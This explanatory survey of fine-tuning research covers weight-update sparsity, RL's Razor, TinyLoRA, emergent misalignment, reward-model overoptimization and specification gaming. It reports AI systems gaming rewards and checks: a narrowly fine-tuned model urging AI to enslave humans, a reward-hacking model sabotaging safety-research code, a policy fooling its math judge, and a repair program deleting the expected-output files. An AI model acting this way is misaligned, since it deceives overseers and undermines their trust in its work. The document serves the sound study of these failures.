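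Later work traced much of the sparsity to rounding. Developers usually run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that rounding to this format erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes accumulate. A weight of 0.01 has to change by about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes. At a typical learning rate, one training step moves the weight by about 0.000003, so it needs roughly 13 steps in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, about 99 percent of the weights looked unchanged after any one step, although about 99 percent had a nonzero gradient.

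Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, but the sparsity was gone.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test for whether a weight had changed and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged. The choice of test makes a large difference. For the model DeepScaleR, the stricter test gives 54 percent, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77 percent with the looser one. Zhu and colleagues do not think rounding is the whole explanation, because the visible changes tend to fall in the same places across training runs. They compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained on different data with different algorithms. In one layer, about 58 percent of the weights changed by either of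 two runs were changed by both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates.

Longer training changes more of the weights. Among the models that Zhu and colleagues examined from that starting point, two versions of ProRL, an unusually long training run, left 36 and 38 percent of the weights unchanged, while the three shorter runs left between 45 and 54 percent unchanged. Wu and colleagues also found that the share of unchanged weights fell steadily during training in two smaller models, although accuracy went up and down.

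Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse updates make models easier to merge. For a pair of supervised models with seven billion weights each, every standard merging method scored higher on grade-school math problems than the two parents' average. For a pair of models trained by reinforcement learning, every method scored lower than the parents' average. In each layer, the two reinforcement learning updates were nearly at right angles, so their directions were almost unrelated. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding, since two runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated directions. It also limits the earlier finding that models fine-tuned from the same start can usually be joined by a straight line of low loss.

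The measurements support Pope's view that fine-tuning keeps a model close to its starting weights. But many different solutions can lie close to the same starting weights, and the distance a model moves is not enough to determine which one training found.

### RL's Razor

Output probabilities are a better guide to behavior than weights, and they provide stronger evidence that fine-tuning keeps a model close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues studied why models forget old skills when they learn new ones. They trained a language model with three billion weights on math, science questions and software tool use, and a robot controller to pick up a can. For each task, they ran dozens of versions of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated skills.

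Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could both teach models the new tasks, but the supervised models lost much more of their earlier ability. In math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop elsewhere. The reinforcement learning models' scores on earlier tasks hardly changed.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to recognize both handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. The KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 percent, and some networks forgot a lot after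 small changes in their weights. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

This result uses the KL divergence averaged over the original model's outputs, which is the opposite direction from the usual penalty. In the small network, the usual direction did almost as well, at 93 percent.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced. A model trained only on its own correct answers stayed about as close to the base model as one trained with full reinforcement learning. Training on answers from elsewhere, including wrong ones to avoid, gave results like those of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also worked out which set of fully correct labels was closest to the small network's starting behavior. After supervised fine-tuning on those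 labels, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

They also proved that when rewards are either 0 or 1, policy gradient training converges, under suitable conditions, to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among all policies that always earn the reward. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, one acceptable answer 30 percent of the time, and another 10 percent of the time. The nearest policy that always earns the reward keeps the ratio between the acceptable answers, giving them 75 and 25 percent of the time, and is 0.92 nats from the starting policy. Supervised training on the rarer answer alone would end 2.3 nats away.

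This is the kind of locality that critics of the extreme-optimizer picture have in mind, and it appears without anyone imposing a penalty. But the theorem concerns the nearest policy *that always earns the reward*. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and writes code that tricks the tests once in 100, and both earn full reward. The nearest policy that always earns the reward cheats 99 percent of the time and is 4.6 nats from the starting model, while a policy that always solves the task honestly is 9.2 nats away. If the two starting rates were swapped, the nearest policy would be honest 99 percent of the time. A preference for nearby solutions therefore favors whichever the starting model produces more often, exploits or honest solutions.

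Shenfeld and colleagues add that they do not know whether their results hold for the largest models. They also did not study reinforcement learning that reuses older samples, which is popular in practice.

### Thirteen parameters

An update can be tiny by one measure and still change a model's performance a lot. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. The training rewarded correct answers to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers report that accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent with 13 numbers and to 95 percent with 120.

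Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, TinyLoRA uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the few strongest directions in the original matrix, and the P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, and many matrices in the network can share the same ones. Changing one of these numbers shifts a huge number of weights at once in a fixed pattern. Training 13 parameters can therefore change a huge number of weights, but only along 13 directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with a minority of weights changing in almost every available direction.

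The gain from 76 to 91 percent may be overstated. A table in the same paper lists 88.2 percent, taken from another study, as the untrained model's score, and 76.0 percent as the score of a smaller model with three billion weights. Measured from 88.2, the 13 parameters would have added about four points. This discrepancy does not affect the results on harder problems. After training on a more difficult set, the model's average over six math tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters, and to 55.2 percent when training could change all 7.6 billion weights. The 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

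Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward signals which features of the model's answers matter, while a worked example also contains many irrelevant details that the model is trained to store.

They also suggest that such a small update could work because the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers with more reasoning. Two of their findings fit this theory. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

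The effect extends beyond math. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used TinyLoRA on math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and kept 84 to 97 percent of the performance of ordinary LoRA training. On average, the updates compressed to about one 15,000th of the size. They first trained a model with a larger update and then taught a model with a tiny one to imitate it, so the search was less constrained than the size of the final change suggests.

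### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change behavior that the developers did not intend to change. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend a finding they first reported in 2025 in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, and it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer.

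On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment and found it nearly absent in weaker models.

Betley and colleagues ran three controls, and none of the control models became broadly misaligned. The first were trained on secure code, and the second were trained to comply with harmful requests. The third were trained on the same insecure code, but in their training data the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They infer that the intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

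*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) qualifies the third control. The models trained on requested code still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity. The explanation had confined most of the change to a particular context without removing it.

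Other ways of containing the effect have a similar weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. A fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on standard tests whatever the share of insecure code. Under a system prompt about coding, its rate of misaligned answers rose with that share, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. An average over ordinary questions can therefore make a model seem close to its starting point when it has moved a long way in one kind of situation.

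Very small updates can produce emergent misalignment too. LoRA's smallest setting, rank 1, changes a matrix by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough when trained on narrow sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report misalignment rates of up to 40 percent after fine-tuning on these sets, though that figure is not specific to rank-1 adapters.

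The amount of emergent misalignment varies a great deal between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised misalignment on all six tests, including by 23 percentage points on deception and 13 on a general alignment test. But the paper also cites a study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B.

Fine-tuning may not have to move a model far to make it broadly misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the tests, so its true rate is unknown. If it was one in 10,000, raising it to 20 percent could add as little as 1.3 nats of KL divergence per answer. A KL penalty might not register even that, because developers measure KL on the training prompts, which here were all about code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work that uses a KL term to look for ways to fine-tune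 a model without making it broadly misaligned.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on text from elsewhere, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues found to move models furthest, so a defender of RL's Razor could object to them. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides the best answer. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from the company's real training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. Once the model had learned to exploit the tasks, it also began to misbehave in unrelated settings. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of trials.

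Their most informative control changed only the training prompt, which now told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment did not appear. Further training on ordinary conversations made the original model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The experiment shows that learning a narrow exploit through on-policy training can lead to broad misconduct. It does not show how often a model would discover the exploits unaided, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

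### Whether small updates only bring out what was already there

Critics can reasonably reply that a 26-byte update cannot contain a course in mathematics, and that 6,000 code samples cannot teach a model what a hitman is. Such updates may only select among behaviors the model learned in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning stays local in an important sense even when the visible behavior changes a lot, and it is unlikely to reach the strange, superhuman strategies in the extreme-optimizer argument.

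Research on emergent misalignment offers some support for the view that fine-tuning stays close to where a model starts. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model with no assistant training, so the bad behavior did not come from that training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before narrow fine-tuning, and could partly predict from it how misaligned the model's answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong alternative solution that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall.

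Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Fine-tuned models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them with many attempts and could solve almost every problem that the fine-tuned ones could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made good answers more frequent without adding new abilities.

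Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference policy. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed on every attempt.

Both results can be correct. Yue and colleagues studied ordinary training runs, mostly on subjects that pretraining covers well, such as math and code. The ProRL gains came from a longer run that included less familiar puzzles. The weight measurements by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues fit this reading, since more weights changed in the ProRL models than in models from shorter runs, though changing more weights is not evidence of a new ability. The 2026 studies of small updates provide only indirect evidence on this dispute. The 13-parameter result supports the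 view of Yue and colleagues for math problems in Qwen models. Zhu, Alur and Kang cite recent findings that reinforcement learning fits models to their training examples and generalizes poorly even to similar tasks, which is another reason to doubt that it usually creates broad new skills.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every text some probability, so in a trivial sense it already contains every answer. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts will find no solution about 77 percent of the time, and the problem will seem out of reach. Training that raises the success rate to 90 percent moves the policy by about 5.9 nats. Researchers could call that change either a new ability or the sharpening of an old one.

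Reinforcement learning can also combine skills the base model already has into plans it would almost never produce. Suppose a task needs ten unusual steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will complete the whole task once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for an experiment to observe. But it will complete a shorter task with two such steps once in 100 attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. If training on short tasks raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model will complete the long task about 60 percent of the time.

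The same arithmetic applies to harmful plans, so critics can take limited reassurance from the idea that fine-tuning only brings out existing behavior. Pretraining text describes a great deal of fraud, sabotage and manipulation, so a model does not have to invent the steps. Developers also can't easily find out in advance which harmful behaviors a model has already learned. If they sample 1,000 replies from a base model, they have about a 90 percent chance of missing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies, yet training that happens to reward the behavior could make it routine. Over a long task, the total KL budget is a better bound on this amplification than the number of changed weights.

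## Experiments on pushing a proxy reward too far

Fine-tuning can make a rare behavior common, and a developer who watches only the proxy reward cannot tell whether the change is an improvement. To find out, the developer has to check the true objective repeatedly during optimization, which is expensive if people do the grading. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human graders with a six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true objective. They then trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices instead of the human choices normally used.

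Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as the preferred one. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

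### The two curves

Gao and colleagues described the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average reward they set to zero. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's flaws then lower it. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

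For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β × d, and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws, and loses the whole gain at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion.

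Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it is probably wrong for very small changes.

With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and declined less afterward, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable model will exploit a given proxy sooner, though it rests on only two policy sizes.

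At any given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, while a well-aimed change that adds little KL can alter behavior a great deal. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized. At equal proxy reward, the methods' results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

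The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the decline, because independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in gold reward without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even after extra length stops helping. One remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this in k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the final gold reward, if the coefficients stay the same between rounds.

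### How far best-of-n reaches

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the replies. Let u be a reply's percentile under the proxy, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. The average of ln u for the winning reply is −1/n, so

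KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If some replies tie, the formula gives an upper limit. The 60,000 draws in the largest experiment amount to only about 10 nats.

The winning score depends on how the scores are distributed. The table compares a normal curve with a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution of index 2, in which the probability of exceeding x times the minimum is 1/x².

| Draws | KL (nats) | Expected best, normal (standard deviations above average) | Expected best, Pareto (multiples of the minimum) |
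|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 1,800 |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to a million takes 10,000 times as much compute. It raises the best score by only 2.4 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed, but multiplies it by 100 if they follow a Pareto distribution. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, and the theorems on heavy tails rely on this weakness of the measure.

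Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the starting model, yet it still overoptimizes. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten draws, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100 draws, it gave the highest score to a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model scored much lower. Neither reply is an extreme optimum in any ordinary sense, but the additional draws gave the proxy more chances to make a mistake.

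### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but they found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal curve,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 percent, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 4.2 standard deviations, and raising the KL budget above 8.7 nats does not increase that limit. A hundred times as many comparisons would increase it to only about 5.2.

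To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the number of draws that gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, the plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57 percent. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm when the labels had no noise.

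This changes the practical advice from the 2022 experiments. A developer should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so in best-of-n the number of draws should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. More data allows harder optimization, but the extra gain is small.

The theorem explains why the gain has a ceiling better than it explains why true reward later falls. Its proof constructs an ideal proxy that gives each reply the best estimate the comparisons allow, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. Real proxies score some replies too high, and the decline depends on those errors. Aouad and colleagues also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies that imitates the optimum under a KL penalty, and did not fine-tune any policies.

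### Using the scores less greedily

A developer with a flawed proxy can also choose how much to rely on its highest scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studied soft best-of-n, which draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The scores have no effect when λ is zero, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

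One experiment used a proxy with a known flaw. The proxy agreed with the true reward on most of 60,000 replies to a single prompt, but among its highest-scoring replies, a higher score meant a lower true reward. When the flaw affected only the top 5 percent of replies, best-of-n with 50 draws would include at least one affected reply about 92 percent of the time. From around that point, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n.

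Khalaf and colleagues then trained small proxies on the choices of a gold model and tested them on 800 prompts, with 12,600 replies for each prompt. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen λ reached the peak. Where the proxy was wrong throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy. Their tuning method needs some true rewards to find λ, and developers often lack these.

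They also state a theorem that as selection grows stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Overoptimization is therefore only one possible outcome, and the average can also rise steadily. But the theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, and it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose a reply is useful only if the proxy ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent. A single random reply is useful about 40 percent of the time, the proxy's top choice from 5 replies about 56 percent, from 50 about 5 percent and from 5,000 about 99 percent. The average rises, falls and rises again, so a decline in true reward doesn't prove that further search will keep lowering it.

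In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unfamiliar replies. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's ordinary replies. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar replies, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward. Some exploration methods do the reverse and reward an agent for reaching states it predicts badly.

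The true objective in this experiment was a correct answer, so no gold model was needed. A three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 replies to each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of replies and at 512 replies. The caution network was trained only on grade-school math questions from GSM8K, so its training did not cover the other two tests.

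| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues say that accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with caution, although their table shows a drop of 1.5 points after the peak. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar reply worked best. Without caution, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell almost to zero within 512 draws. The KL divergence at that point was at most 5.2 nats, so a policy can fail almost completely while staying fairly close to its starting point by that measure.

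In one example, the reply that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format. With caution applied, that reply fell to 996th place. This partly supports the skeptic in the LessWrong debate, who expected a sensible agent to distrust unfamiliar options that score well. But part of the benefit may come from favoring replies in the expected format, and the method could also reject a good answer for being unusual.

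### Robots that check their movements in a simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n to simulated robots. A policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicted the result of each over five time steps, and a scoring rule combined safety with progress on the task. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest score and then planned again. The researchers added errors only to the simulator used for scoring. These errors either shifted the positions of objects, typically by several centimeters in each direction, or made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

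Across 60 tasks, more search still helped on average, though the simulators' errors removed much of the benefit. Robots that took the policy's only proposal finished safely 43.8 percent of the time. Choosing from 75 proposals raised this to 47.0 percent with the flawed simulators and 49.8 percent with an accurate one. Safety violations fell from 10.3 percent to 9.1 percent with the flawed simulators and to 4.5 percent with the accurate one.

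Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. In one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with errors in object positions, going from 30 to 75 proposals raised the predicted score while the accurate score of the same movements fell slightly. Safe completions dropped from 16 to 10 out of 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, so these cases show that a decline can happen but not how common it is.

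Their analysis of individual decisions is stronger evidence of a systematic problem. They considered a rule that rejects every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe and picks the best remaining one. On saved decisions with errors in object positions, the rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times when it had five proposals and 161 times when it had 75. A safety filter based on the same faulty predictions cannot catch these mistakes.

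Soft selection also helped here. With 75 proposals, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it responded too strongly. It made little difference when the simulated object positions were wrong. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress helped in some conditions and hurt in others.

### Steering training away from sharp peaks

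The previous experiments kept the policy fixed and changed only how its outputs were selected. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines training, and argues that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the weights would lose much of the score. Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient, which pushes training toward flatter regions. Periodically resetting the reference policy has a similar effect if training continues long enough between resets, because the gradient shrinks after the reward levels off.

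On a summarization task with a gold model of eight billion parameters, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty for three of four policies and were about equal to it for the fourth. For one of the three, a policy with a billion parameters, the share of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary rose from 62 to 78 percent. No strength of the ordinary penalty matched the resets for these three policies, whereas in the 2022 experiments the penalty only determined how far a policy moved along the same curve.

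Another experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using a language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but the model still learned to fool it. Accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without regularization, but rose to 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and 67.8 percent with gradient regularization. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the replies filled up with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

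When a program checked the answers and their format instead, unregularized training raised accuracy from 37.5 to 72.9 percent. The policy optimized just as freely in both cases, but the program was much harder to exploit. Gradient regularization raised accuracy only slightly more, to 75.7 percent. It also doesn't protect against an exploit in a broad, flat region, where small changes to the weights leave the false reward intact.

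### When the gold reward is itself a model

Comparing a proxy with a gold model can show when their scores diverge, but not when either diverges from human judgment. In the riddle experiment, the answer "A sponge" got a gold reward of 0.48. The reply selected by proxy reward from 30,000 draws defined a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in, and it got a gold reward of 0.55. Most people would call the second answer worse, but it counts as an improvement in the experiment because its gold reward is higher.

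Shared mistakes are a particular concern because the gold model and the proxies often have similar designs and training data. If both overrate long replies, optimization can make replies longer and raise both scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with the gap between what human graders choose and what they actually want. In one test of gradient regularization, the same GPT model supplied the preferences for training and judged the final replies, so any bias it had would favor the method.

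The GSM8K and robot experiments avoid this problem by checking answers and simulated outcomes directly, and they still show that more search can make results worse, but they cover only tasks where such checks are possible. Gao and colleagues also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

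## Weak optimizers that found exploits in simulators and games

Simulators and games usually calculate their scores with ordinary code, and researchers have optimized such scores for decades with very simple methods. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, makes slightly altered copies of a candidate solution, keeps the copies that score best, and repeats. It is a local optimizer and cannot predict the effects of its changes, but it has often produced solutions its users never intended.

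### Five cases from 1997 to 2019

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one account, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a brake that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The simulator gave high scores for putting little stress on the plane and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but solutions with almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

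GenProg is a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, a repair scored well if its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave every candidate a perfect score when the files were missing.

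OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'. OpenAI did not name the algorithm or report how much training the agent needed.

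The search is much better documented for Q\*bert, an Atari game about jumping between platforms. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s to train a network with 1.7 million weights, starting from random values. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to their weights, had each copy play once, and moved the network toward a weighted average of the 50 best. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, enough for at most a few thousand rounds.

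In one solution, the agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For unknown reasons, the game did not advance to the second level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record was around 24,000, and according to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers did not know about the bug. But when the researchers tested the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, it scored poorly in 22 games.

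Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded for handling objects. The researchers used proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method designed to keep each update small.

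After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later, the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they had grabbed moved with them. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

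These cases are old, but simple training still finds exploits. In the 2026 experiments on gradient regularization, for example, a small language model learned to fool its math judge.

### What makes an exploit reachable

A local optimizer can reach an exploit if partial versions of the exploit already score better. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for walking or crawling, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a pole of height h topples, its center moves sideways by h/2, so each extra meter of height adds 0.05 meters per second to its average speed. Growing slightly taller therefore always helped, whereas early versions of a leg might not have raised the score at all.

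Designers often add partial rewards because they make a task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) points out that these rewards can change which policy is best, and gives the boat race as an example. One exception is a reward that depends only on progress and is taken back when progress is lost. If a boat gained ten points for moving forward one section and lost ten for moving back, it would earn nothing by going in a full circle.

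An optimizer can still find an exploit that gives no partial credit if a single change triggers it. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. A move half as far away might have achieved nothing, but the design of the player's neural network let a modest change in its output produce a huge change in distance.

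More trials raise the chance of such a lucky change. Suppose one in a million altered networks triggers a bug. An algorithm that tests 798 networks per round tests about 1.6 million in 2,000 rounds, which gives it about an 80 percent chance of triggering the bug at least once.

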